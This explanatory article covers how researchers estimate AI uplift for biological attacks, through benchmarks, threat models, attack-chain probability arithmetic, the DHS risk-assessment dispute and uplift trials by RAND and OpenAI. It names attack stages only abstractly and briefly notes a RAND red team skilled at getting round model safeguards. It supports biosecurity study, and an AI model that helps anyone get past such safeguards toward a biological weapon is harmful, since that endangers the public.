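# How researchers assess the risk of AI-enabled biological attacks

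## What do these assessments ask, and who makes them?

An AI-enabled biological attack would be the deliberate release of a disease-causing organism or a toxin by people who had used an AI system to help them plan, prepare or carry it out. Governments restricted the use of biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol of 1925 and outlawed the weapons themselves in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Concern later extended from states to groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that tried to make biological weapons and failed. Such attempts have been very rare, so researchers have almost no record from which to estimate the probability of an attack. They base their estimates instead on tests of AI models, experiments with volunteers, historical cases and the judgement of specialists.

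AI came into the subject in earnest in 2023. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, trace the question to a classroom exercise at MIT, in which chatbots gave students information about potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. Later that year a White House executive order called for evaluations of whether AI makes such weapons easier to develop. By July 2025 every published safety framework from a leading AI company mentioned biological risk, according to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), a post by the developer of the Claude models. (An LLM, or large language model, is a system like ChatGPT or Claude that learns from huge amounts of text.)

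### Knowledge, uplift and risk

Much of the disagreement about this risk comes from people answering different questions. The easiest thing to measure is how well a model answers questions about biology. Researchers write a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and compare the model's score with that of experts. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers the troubleshooting of laboratory work, the leading model scored 43.8%, while virologists answering within their own specialities scored 22.1%. The test did not require anyone to carry out an experiment, so, as Chan and colleagues point out, the result does not establish that anyone could complete one from start to finish.

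It is harder to find out whether a model lets a person do something they could not otherwise have done. Assessors call this gain uplift, and they measure it against a baseline, which is the success rate people reach without the AI system. In most experiments, the people in the baseline group can use the internet. The MIT exercise had no baseline, because no second group of students looked for the same information with a search engine. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) object in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* that the exercise therefore could not show what the chatbots had added.

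The choice of baseline can determine an assessment's result. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, compare the companies' definitions of danger, and OpenAI's stands out because it measures a model against the tools available in 2021. That baseline captures all the help AI has added since then. Comparing a model with last year's would capture only the latest gain, and a series of small gains can each seem harmless even when their total is large. The term "uplift" is also used inconsistently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that RAND, an American research organisation, has used it for any gain in human performance from AI, the UK's AI institute has tied it to harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for differences between versions of a model.

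The question governments care about is how much AI changes the chance and scale of real harm. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) asks how to convert a study's result into an estimate of that change. If a study found that an AI system enabled 10% more science graduates to make a virus, how much more likely would a major epidemic be? The study alone would not be enough to answer this. Anterola and colleagues write the expected harm as the number of attempts per year, times the probability that an attempt succeeds, times the harm a success would do. A laboratory trial helps estimate only part of the probability of success, because laboratory work is one of several stages that must all succeed. It provides no information about how many people want to try.

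Two works from 2025 reached very different conclusions. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the available evidence did not support popular concern about AI and biological risk. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, concluded that models could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. The two works relied on different kinds of evidence. Peppin and colleagues looked for people who did measurably better with AI than with the internet, and found no statistically significant gain in studies of models from GPT-4's generation. Brent and McKelvey reasoned from examples of the guidance models gave. Both could be right if users cannot act on good guidance or do not know to ask for it. The evidence has since changed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes controlled studies and new benchmarks as suggesting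 that AI provides substantially more help than the internet alone, and recommends larger studies to confirm this.

### What goes into a threat model

"Could AI help someone make a biological weapon?" is too vague to test. Assessors replace it with a threat model, a stated combination of actor, type of agent, route to harm and scale of harm. The actor matters most for what AI could add, and Righetti sorts actors by number, training and money:

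| Actor | Size and training | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| Non-expert individuals | One to five people, none with more than an undergraduate degree, with a basic set-up at home | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Highly skilled individuals | One to five people with relevant PhDs, perhaps with access to a university facility | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Somewhat capable group | Up to tens of relevant PhDs and a moderately sophisticated facility | $1 million to $100 million |
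| Moderately capable group | More than tens of relevant PhDs and purpose-built facilities, plausibly with state affiliation | $10 million to $1 billion |
| Highly capable group | A world-class team with state-of-the-art facilities, likely with state affiliation | $100 million to $10 billion |

Anterola and colleagues sort potential attackers into four tiers: a novice with basic scientific or technical training, a semi-skilled person at master's level, an expert team with laboratory access, and a state programme. The meaning of "novice" varies between assessments. In the MIT exercise it would have meant students with no scientific training, while in Righetti's table it includes someone with a biology degree.

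The agent can be known or novel, and transmissible or not. A novel agent must also be designed and tested. A transmissible agent can spread beyond the people the release reaches and infect others far from the original target. This is one of Anthropic's two reasons for putting biology ahead of other dangers; the other is that advances in biotechnology have made materials less of an obstacle. Deliberate release is the most obvious route to harm, but Righetti also lists accidental release and coercive threats, in which possessing the agent is enough to cause harm.

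Definitions vary enormously in the scale of harm they require. California's law on frontier AI, SB-53, counts an event as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over a billion dollars of damage. Righetti uses "epidemic" for an event that causes at least 10,000 excess deaths within three years. The higher of Anthropic's two danger levels refers to damage far beyond that of COVID-19.

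Righetti's own analysis covers only the individuals in the first two rows. It considers up to five people, skilled or not, who engineer a virus and cause an epidemic without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. This definition excludes Aum Shinrikyo, which had more than five people working on weapons. The focus is reasonable because epidemics could kill more people than most other threats, and lone actors are among the least able to succeed today, so AI could change their prospects the most. However, Righetti's numbers don't cover all biological risk, and the report calls for separate analysis of state programmes and of non-transmissible agents.

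### Why results do not transfer

The same AI system can help some actors much more than others. Chan and colleagues expect a lone actor to gain information and troubleshooting help but to remain limited by their own laboratory skill. An organised group can pool skills and equipment to put the same information into practice. Insiders may already have passed the checks that would stop an outsider. A state gains least relative to its existing capability, which is already high, but a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms because the state has more staff and facilities to use it.

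The task matters as much as the actor. In a 2026 study of biology tasks done on a computer, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. In a randomised trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. Each result covers only one kind of work, so reading just one could leave someone too alarmed or too reassured. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) tabulates the human studies since 2023. They range from a classroom exercise to written attack plans to laboratory pilots with eight and ten people, so averaging their results would be meaningless.

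Results also depend on which model was tested, and this is the part of an assessment that goes out of date fastest. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the transcripts of the 2025 laboratory trial and found that the models had often given incorrect advice. Newer models gave better advice. The trial's null result was therefore partly due to the models of mid-2025, and it does not establish a fixed limit on what novices can do with AI.

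The same AI model can receive opposite verdicts under different threat models. In April 2026, Anthropic continued as a precaution to treat Claude Opus 4.7 as past its lower danger level, which concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, but judged that it had not passed the upper level, which concerns expert-backed teams. The remedies also depend on the attacker. According to a policy analysis reported in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but countering a state programme mostly requires deterrence.

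### Wider access and a higher ceiling

AI could raise biological risk by letting more people do what experts can already do, or by giving experts abilities that nobody has yet. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, Sandbrink (2023) linked each effect to a kind of software. Language models mainly lower barriers, because they gather scattered knowledge, explain it to non-specialists and help when an experiment goes wrong. Biological design tools learn from biological data, such as protein sequences, and help their users design new proteins or other biological agents. They mainly raise the ceiling of harm, which is the worst harm a sophisticated actor could cause. Sandbrink expected that if both were available without safeguards, more people would be able to cause this greater harm.

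More than fifty experts at a June 2025 meeting were still discussing much the same pair of risks, which they called diffusion and amplification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026). The distinction matters for interpreting the evidence because trials with novices can detect only wider access. To detect a higher ceiling, a researcher would have to show experts using AI to do something no expert could do without it. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* lists this "super-expert" uplift as the most challenging of the hard cases in its field. The available evidence of a higher ceiling is still indirect, and Chan and colleagues know of no published study in which AI designed a novel human pathogen that experiments then validated.

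Chatbot companies' safeguards also largely don't cover design tools. Chan's group cites an analysis of 57 leading biological AI tools, which found that 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

The distinction between the two kinds of software has started to blur, and Sandbrink never presented it as permanent. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that AI agents, language models that carry out tasks by themselves, can manage initial interactions with specialised biological tools. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, warns in its brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* that combining the two may create capabilities that tests of either alone would miss. The two effects are still worth separating, but one product may now produce both.

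### Who does the work

AI companies can test their own models before release and with the safeguards switched off. Outsiders can do so only when a company gives them access. The companies also see how people use their products. In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases of scientists using Claude for worrying biological research (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). But a company that tests its own model has a commercial interest in the result.

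Several organisations outside the AI companies each specialise in one part of the problem. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, designed the virology test and evaluates AI agents. RAND has run red-team exercises, in which volunteers play the attacker on paper, and it studies how informative benchmark scores are. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks no longer yield useful information and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult ones. Active Site ran the 2025 laboratory trial.

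Other people turn such results into estimates of risk. Righetti wrote the report on lone attackers at GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. The Forecasting Research Institute helped run the survey used to check it, in which six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) gave their own estimates. SaferAI, a non-profit, contributed a general method with six steps: define scenarios, build a risk model for each, quantify the baseline, choose indicators of AI capability, estimate the uplift, and add up the results. When Anterola and colleagues applied the method to biology, they found too little evidence to support a numerical limit.

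Governments have information that nobody else has about what real groups intend. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute test models before release under voluntary arrangements, and Anthropic says they provide insights into threats that a company could not gain alone.

The groups that make these assessments are less independent of one another than this map suggests. Three of the four early studies that Peppin and colleagues reviewed involved the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific. Funding also links the groups. In 2025, Anthropic was co-sponsoring a large laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum.

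### What stays unpublished

Much of this evidence is never published in full. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that thorough studies are rare, expensive and subject to legal and ethical constraints, and that some evaluators withhold their results entirely because they are sensitive. An account detailed enough for readers to check where a model helped would also show an attacker what to ask. Intelligence about actual groups is often classified. Researchers also cannot ethically have volunteers build a weapon, so they use harmless substitute tasks, and even fully published results would come from tasks that differ from a real attack.

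Some omissions are harder to excuse. RAND did not name the models it tested in its early red-team study. Peppin and colleagues criticize Anthropic for reporting "minor uplift" for Claude 3 without giving the number of participants or making clear whether the result was statistically significant. Model versions and test settings would rarely help an attacker, but without them nobody can repeat a study once the model changes or combine its result with others. Outside readers often cannot tell whether a published evaluation overstates or understates the risk.

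Delay makes this worse. One participant at the Federation of American Scientists meeting observed that research shaping policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and used models from 2022. Several participants proposed publishing findings while sharing sensitive details, under protection, with selected people. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) suggests that government AI institutes work with national security agencies and use classified data to design their tests. Either arrangement would probably improve official decisions, but outside readers would still have to accept the confidential parts without being able to check them.

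## How is an attack divided into stages?

Assessors divide a biological attack into an attack chain, a sequence of stages that must all succeed before the attack causes harm. They do this because nobody can directly measure how likely a whole attack is to succeed, and it is easier to judge how likely someone is to get through one stage. They estimate the chance of passing each stage and multiply the estimates. This method relies on assumptions about what attackers can do and how they make choices, which American risk analysts were debating long before chatbots became a concern.

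### The published stages

OpenAI's version of the chain has five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Anterola and colleagues compared it with earlier models from Gryphon Scientific and the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, and chose six stages: ideation, acquisition, enhancement, formulation, delivery and evasion.

The two lists mostly agree, but their third stages differ, so an estimate made for one can't simply be used for the other. Evasion makes more sense as a condition that applies throughout than as the last stage, since the authorities could stop an attacker at any point. A stage may also be listed even if no one can test it. For example, Anterola and colleagues found no test aimed specifically at delivery.

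### How the stages combine

For a chain of k stages, the probability that an attempt succeeds is

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Here p₁ is the probability of passing the first stage, p₂ is the probability of passing the second for someone who has passed the first, and so on. Because each probability is conditional on success at every earlier stage, the formula, known as the chain rule of probability, is exact even if the stages are not independent.

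In an invented example, an attack has four stages, A to D, with probabilities chosen for easy arithmetic. An attempt succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.01, or 1%. The table shows how this total would change if AI help made one stage certain to succeed and left the other three unchanged.

| Stage | Starting probability | Total if this stage became certain | Largest possible multiplication |
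|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 1.25% | 1.25 times |
| B | 0.10 | 10% | 10 times |
| C | 0.50 | 2% | 2 times |
| D | 0.25 | 4% | 4 times |

Improving one stage can multiply the overall probability of success by at most 1 divided by that stage's starting probability, because no probability can exceed 1. Most people would pass stage A anyway, so even perfect help with it barely changes the overall probability. A model could therefore score very well on a test related to stage A without adding much risk.

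Moderate gains at several stages can matter more than a large gain at one. If an AI system raised the probabilities of B, C and D each by half, to 0.15, 0.75 and 0.375, the total would rise to about 3.4%, which is more than perfect help with C alone would achieve. An assessor who looked at each gain separately might still call it modest. Anterola and colleagues take this possibility seriously because biological design tools and laboratory automation may lower several barriers at once.

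They also argue that even very large gains at the stages that depend on information may not raise the total probability much while the stages that depend on physical work and practical skill remain hard. In the example, perfect help at A, C and D would raise the total to only 10%, because it can never exceed the probability of the hardest stage. But 10% is still ten times the starting figure. A hard stage caps the probability of success but still allows a large proportional increase from a low starting point. If one success would cause enormous harm, a tenfold increase matters even when most attempts still fail.

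Errors multiply in the same way. If an assessor sets the probability of each of six stages a fifth too low, the overall probability comes out nearly three-quarters too low. The number of stages can also distort the result. Splitting a stage in two shouldn't change the overall probability, but someone who guesses a reasonable-sounding 70% for each of ten stages ends up below 3% overall, a figure they might never have chosen if asked for it directly.

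### Stages with more than one way through

The simple product treats every stage as a single gate. Anterola and colleagues think this is wrong for acquisition and delivery, where someone who fails by one route might succeed by another. For a stage like that, they work out the chance that every route fails and subtract it from one:

P(stage) = 1 − (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ)

In this formula, r₁ is the probability of succeeding by the first route, r₂ by the second, and so on. Suppose stage B in the example has three routes, each with a probability of 0.1. The chance that all three fail is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so the chance of passing B is 0.271, which makes the probability that the whole attempt succeeds 2.7%. An assessor who considered only one route would report 1%, understating the risk by almost a factor of three. Closing one of the three routes would only reduce the total to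 1.9%.

This formula can also overstate the risk. It assumes that the attacker can try every route, and that failing by one route does not change the chance of failing by another. If the attacker has the time or money for only one attempt, their chance of success is only that of the route they pick. If all three routes need a skill the attacker lacks, all three will probably fail. In such cases, the right figure will usually lie between the single-route estimate and the formula's. Anterola and colleagues leave open how many usable alternatives exist, and expect the answer to depend on the attacker.

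### Why success at one stage predicts success at the next

Because the same people attempt every stage, a team with enough laboratory experience to pass one difficult stage is more likely than an average team to pass another that needs the same experience. The chain rule accounts for this if the assessor estimates the probability of passing each stage for people who have passed the earlier ones. A researcher who gives task C to one group of volunteers and task D to another does not measure that probability, because the second group may include people who would have failed task C.

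Splitting the people in the example into two equal groups, skilled and unskilled, shows the size of the error. If skilled people pass C 90% of the time and D 45% of the time, and unskilled people pass them 10% and 5% of the time, the averages are 50% and 25%, as in the table. Multiplying those averages suggests that 12.5% of people would pass both stages, but 20.5% would, because nine out of ten people who reach D are skilled. The correct conditional probability for D is 41%, and if A and B are equally hard for both groups, the whole attempt succeeds 1.64% of the time instead of 1%.

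Anterola and colleagues deal with this by estimating the chain separately for each tier of actor. In the GovAI model of lone attackers, Righetti likewise sets separate success rates for different types of people. This reduces the error but doesn't remove it, because two people with the same degree can differ greatly in practical skill. Anterola and colleagues don't resolve whether experts allow for such differences in their estimates.

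It is hard to settle any of this with data. Analysts of cyberattacks can compare their estimates with records of real breaches and with attacks on simulated networks, but analysts of biological attacks have little comparable data. Consulting more experts can improve the estimates and show how much the experts disagree. However, as Anterola and colleagues concede, researchers cannot validate the numbers against attacks that have never happened.

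### The Homeland Security assessment

The US government had already made estimates for a much larger chain of stages in 2006. A 2004 presidential directive had called on the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess biological threats every two years, so that officials could decide where to spend money on defence. DHS took its method, probabilistic risk assessment, from nuclear safety, where engineers use it to estimate how a series of failures could lead to a reactor accident.

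The central tool is an event tree. Each branching point represents an event with several possible outcomes, whose probabilities can depend on what happened earlier. Each path through the tree is a scenario, and its probability is the product of the probabilities along it, as for stages A to D. The National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body that reviewed the assessment, describes a tree of 17 stages grouped into six phases. Five of the stages gave the authorities a chance to detect or interrupt the attack, so the attackers had to evade them throughout the sequence.

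In theory, the tree could have about 350 million paths for each biological agent, though the largest tree that DHS reported had 192,928 scenarios. DHS asked specialists for thousands of conditional probabilities. For each one, the specialists gave a range of possible values and said how plausible they found them. A computer then drew values at random from these ranges and recalculated the tree 500 times for each agent, a procedure called Monte Carlo simulation. After combining the probabilities with estimates of deaths, DHS ranked 28 agents by their share of the total risk.

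The National Research Council published its review of the DHS assessment in September 2008, in a report subtitled *A Call for Change*. It recommended that nobody base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected it. The reviewing committee thought the models were far more detailed than the data could support. It also objected to presenting results as shares of a total, because officials cannot tell from a share whether the top-ranked threat is grave or merely the largest of several small ones.

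But the committee's main objection was that DHS had treated terrorists' decisions as random events, like pump failures in a reactor, and had asked experts to supply their probabilities in advance. A terrorist can look at the defences before picking a target. The committee said that the probability of an adversary's choice "should be an output of analysis, not an input".

As one alternative, the National Research Council suggested keeping the tree but replacing the terrorist's random events with decisions that maximise expected damage. Another proposal had three moves, in which the government invests in defences, the attacker observes them and chooses the most damaging attack still available, and the government then uses those defences to limit the damage. The committee also proposed a model based on game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In all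 of these, changing the defences also changes the predicted attack, whereas in the 2006 tree the attacker's probabilities would stay the same until someone asked the experts for new estimates.

### The department's defence

In a long response to a draft of the report, DHS (2008) said that the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had considered what terrorists want and how they decide, so the numbers already reflected an intelligent adversary. DHS also said that a committee member had agreed at a 2007 meeting that this was entirely possible.

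DHS also argued that the committee's alternatives overestimated terrorists' ability to predict the damage an attack would cause. A model in which the attacker always picks the most damaging option assumes that the attacker knows which option that is. Even after years of specialised modelling, the US government could not always predict the consequences of an attack, and DHS doubted that terrorists could do better. A realistic model would need data on how much damage terrorists believe each option would cause, and there were none. This is a serious problem for the alternatives, because they avoid estimating what attackers will do only by making assumptions about what attackers know and want, and those assumptions are doubtful too.

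DHS also made a persuasive case for having specialists give ranges of probabilities. The committee had said they should give single probabilities, because the average result would be the same. DHS replied that without the ranges, officials would have seen only a ranking, with no sign of how uncertain it was. Officials need to know that uncertainty to decide how far to trust the estimates.

The rest of the exchange was largely about who had misunderstood whom. DHS found only one real mathematical error in its work and said that it did not affect the relative rankings. It also noted that the committee's interim report had called the method "adequate but incomplete". The committee said it had changed its mind because it saw the full assessment only after that report, but DHS said that key members had received the assessment months before the report came out. In public, DHS said that it valued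 the review and would adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable recommendations" in later updates.

### Do attackers have probabilities?

The argument then continued in the journal *Risk Analysis*, with some of the same people on each side. Ezell, Bennett, von Winterfeldt and colleagues defended the use of probabilistic methods to assess terrorism risk in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). Bennett had managed the DHS assessment, and Ezell and von Winterfeldt had surveyed expert opinion for the department's reply. Brown and Cox responded in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (2011). Brown had sat on the National Research Council's committee and helped develop its three-move model.

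Ezell and colleagues proposed expected consequences as a useful first measure of terrorism risk. They multiplied the likelihood of an attack by its chance of success and its consequences, much as Anterola and colleagues later did. They argued that all probabilities, whether for terrorism, storms or machinery, depend on what the assessor currently knows. On this view, a 10% probability of an attack describes how unsure the analyst is about whether terrorists will attack, even though their decision may be entirely deliberate.

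Brown and Cox replied that the analyst's uncertainty can be a poor guide when the attacker has its own information. In their simplest example, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who learns of the ranking avoids the top two, expecting strong defences, and the bottom two, expecting failure, and so chooses the middle one. The attacks that the experts thought most likely then have no chance of happening. A different attacker might copy whichever attack the experts rated most likely to succeed, in which case any ranking, even a random one, would prove correct.

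These examples require the attacker to know the defender's analysis, which a government can keep secret, but another of Brown and Cox's examples does not. In it, an attacker can carry out only one of two plans, A, which has a 30% chance of working, or B, which has a 60% chance. Without protection, a successful attack would kill one million people. The defender can protect fully against one plan, reducing the deaths if it succeeds to 100,000, or partly against both, reducing them to 200,000. If the attacker has to choose on these odds, B is the obvious choice, so the defender should protect fully against B.

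Now suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. There is a 40% chance of discovering that it wouldn't, in which case the attacker switches to A. Protecting only against B saves 540,000 lives on average, while dividing protection between A and B saves 576,000. The defender's original estimates of success were correct but led to the worse decision because they left out what the attacker might learn.

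Mixing skilled and unskilled attackers in the same data can also make the less effective method look more effective. In a set of invented records, attacks of type A succeeded 46% of the time and attacks of type B only 11%. These rates depended on who chose each method as well as how hard it was, and skilled attackers had mostly chosen A while unskilled attackers had mostly chosen B. Within each group, B worked about twice as often as A: 91% against 50% for the skilled, and 10% against 5% for the unskilled. A defender who relied on the overall rates and strengthened the protection against A could push both groups towards B, the method that worked better for them.

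Ezell and Collins objected in a letter to the journal that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not show that other methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts cannot take account of knowledge they do not have, and that a single counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. Their logic is right, but a counterexample proves only that multiplying threat, success and consequences can mislead, not that it usually does. Ezell and Collins were also right that the examples do not establish how well the alternatives work at full scale.

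Brown and Cox also cited research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock as evidence that expert predictions of political and military events were slightly worse than random guesses. Righetti cites later work by Tetlock and colleagues as evidence that forecasts based on judgement show promise where there are no good comparison cases. That part of Brown and Cox's argument therefore looks weaker now than it did in 2011.

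They recommended that the defender list the sets of probabilities consistent with what attackers might know, rather than look for one correct probability, and choose the defence whose worst expected loss across that list is smallest. They also wanted governments to put more effort into systems that can keep working, or recover quickly, after any severe disruption. This is sensible advice for dividing up a defence budget, but it is less useful for working out how much a new AI model has raised the yearly risk of an attack, because that requires an estimate of likelihood, which the advice does not provide.

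The objection also applies to some probabilities much more than others. Defences and new information can change whether someone decides to attack and which plan they choose, but a laboratory task does not become harder because an analyst has published an estimate of its difficulty. The attack chain is therefore more reliable when it describes a particular type of person attempting a particular plan than when it includes the choice of plan or the decision to attack. AI could affect those choices too, for example by helping attackers judge which plans would fail. This would not always increase the risk. In Brown and Cox's example, an attacker able to check both plans in advance would find 28% of the time that neither would work, and would have no reason to go ahead.

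Righetti's GovAI report draws on this dispute and on advice from the wider literature that modelers should keep the model simple enough for others to follow, discuss the threat in words as well as numbers, and represent a range of expert opinion. The GovAI model has six parameters, all of which readers can change, whereas the Homeland Security tree needed at least 5,448 probabilities for each agent.

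## How is AI help with knowledge and planning measured?

The early stages of an attack chain depend mostly on information, so researchers can test how much an AI system helps with them without handling anything dangerous. They use three main methods. A question benchmark measures what a model knows. In a plan-writing trial, people write plans with or without the model, and specialists score the plans. This measures how much users get out of the model, which can be much less than it knows. In expert red teaming, specialists question the model and judge how useful it would be to an attacker. Red teaming is the best way to find something that nobody thought to put in a test.

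### Question benchmarks

The Virology Capabilities Test is SecureBio's benchmark of laboratory troubleshooting. In its usual format, each question comes with four to ten statements, and an answer counts as correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Random guessing would succeed one time in 16 with four statements and about one time in 1,000 with ten.

This strict marking helps explain why experts score only about 22%. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could consult anything except language models and colleagues. An expert who judged nine out of ten statements correctly still scored zero on the question. The baseline therefore doesn't mean that virologists know only a fifth of their subject, or that a model scoring twice as high knows twice as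 much.

Leading models have kept improving since they passed the expert baseline. Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.4%, compared with 48.3% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, according to *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card (Anthropic's description of its tests of the model). Much weaker models have also caught up with the experts. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports that an open model built for programming roughly matched them on both this test and a companion test about human pathogens. If a programming model can match virologists, an expert-level score no longer distinguishes unusually dangerous models from others.

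Scores are comparable only when they come from the same version of the test. Some developers use a text-only version, which leaves out the questions that need an image. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an expert baseline of 21.1% for this version. Experts score about the same on the full test, but a model that reads text better than images could score noticeably higher on the text-only version.

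A benchmark is saturated when its scores no longer distinguish better models from worse ones. On a set of longer virology tasks that Anthropic uses, the models in *RSP Evaluations* all score between 0.79 and 1.00, which leaves little room to detect improvement. The Virology Capabilities Test is not saturated, since 57% is far from a perfect score, but it has lost its most useful function. When models scored well below experts, their low scores were decent evidence that they could not give expert help. A score far above the experts' does not show that a model can give such help. In *SecureBio AI*, the test's makers call the link between benchmark scores and real-world risk an open question (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026).

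SecureBio now publishes results from more than a dozen measures on a public dashboard, partly to detect saturation as it happens. It has also built tests that require an AI agent to work through a series of steps, and these still expose weaknesses. Mueller and Donoughe report that agents in one of these tests could use protein-design software effectively but applied their knowledge inconsistently over a longer piece of work.

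### RAND's red-team study

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes the first published trial that compared attack plans written with and without a language model. RAND called this experiment a red-team study. Each of the twelve three-person teams worked on one of four invented scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two teams also had a language model from the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours.

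Eight specialists, four judging the biology and four the operation, scored the plans from 1 (could not work) to 9 (flawless). They first scored the plans separately, then met for two days to hear the reasons behind the highest and lowest scores before giving final scores. A plan's overall score was the geometric mean of its biology and operation scores, which is the square root of their product. A plan that is strong in one half and hopeless in the other therefore scores lower than it would with an ordinary average. For example, scores of 9 and 1 give 3 instead of 5.

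Plans from teams with only the internet scored 3.52 on average, and plans from teams with a language model scored 3.30. If the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). No plan in either group reached the part of the scale that RAND labelled satisfactory.

Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of the time could not help with planning a biological attack, but their results support only a weaker conclusion. The published test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a model to about 0.8 points better. A real benefit of half a point would probably have gone undetected, and on this scale a single point can separate a plan with several modest flaws from one with only minor flaws.

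A team's members also affected its score more than access to a model did. RAND added three teams with different backgrounds to one scenario and gave them all access to a model. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or AI, and their plans came last and third from last among all 15. The third team, whose members were skilled at getting round models' safeguards, came first with a score of 5.24. However, the researchers credited that team's diligent reading more than the model. Its plan also didn't go through the scoring meeting, where the other plans lost more than half a point on average. When teams differ this much, a comparison group of four internet-only teams is very unreliable, and one of those four spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of its scenario.

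Refusals recorded in the chat logs may also help explain the null result. One of the two models refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the web. Because the study tested the models with their safeguards working, it could not show how much they would have helped without them.

### OpenAI's study of GPT-4

For *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 people who had taken at least one university course in biology. It randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use GPT-4 as well. The biologists' version of GPT-4 answered dangerous questions directly, while the less experienced participants had the ordinary version.

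Each participant worked alone on five research tasks, one for each stage in OpenAI's version of the attack chain. The tasks involved different agents so nobody could combine the answers into one plan. A specialist from Gryphon Scientific marked the answers out of 10 without knowing who had used GPT-4, and a second specialist checked the marks. The main measure was accuracy, meaning whether an answer included all the key steps. OpenAI also measured completeness, originality, time taken and how difficult participants found the tasks.

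With GPT-4, accuracy rose by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, and completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41 respectively. The model did not save time, and answers scored low for originality in every group. None of the differences was statistically significant.

That verdict depended on how OpenAI did the statistics. Researchers who make many comparisons will probably find a "significant" result by chance, so they often apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, each result would have to meet a threshold of 0.25%. OpenAI says in a footnote that the improvement in accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy and made no correction. Either way, with about 25 people in each arm, the study could detect only very large effects.

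OpenAI argues that the usual statistical rules are a poor fit for this work because they are designed to prevent false alarms, and missing a real danger could be much worse in a test meant to give early warning. This is a good argument against treating "not significant" as "safe", although a looser significance threshold would also produce more false alarms. It would be better to report how large the effect could plausibly be, and then ask whether an effect of that size would matter. OpenAI had no answer to the second question. It used a score of 8 out of 10 as a rough sign of concern, but nobody had established that 8 was the right cutoff. More people reached that score with GPT-4 on almost every task, though the differences were again not statistically significant.

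The completeness result is also hard to interpret. Language models write at length, while people searching the web don't always write down everything they find, so some of the apparent gain may have come from longer answers. The students were a poor stand-in for novices because they were more educated and experienced than OpenAI had intended.

The two studies reassured many people, but Walsh (2024) warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* against treating either as conclusive and recommended using their limitations to design better experiments. The models also soon changed. By 2025, RAND itself had published the warning from Brent and McKelvey, who wanted better benchmarks based on an analysis of the tasks an attacker would have to complete.

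### Novices with the models of 2025

Zhang and colleagues, at Scale AI and SecureBio, designed their study to give novices more time and better tools. They recruited 57 novices, defined as people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy. They answered questions from several benchmarks over two months, alternating between tasks with language models and tasks with only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Each typically did one long computer-based task, either with or without the models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks.

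Participants could use several leading models at once and compare their answers. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with the models, while experts without AI help scored 22.2%. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, novices scored 10.4% with the internet and 41.3% with the models, while experts scored 31.0%. Experts scored higher than novices with models on a test of molecular biology, 32.5% to 25.3%. Novices did better with the models than without them on seven of the eight benchmarks.

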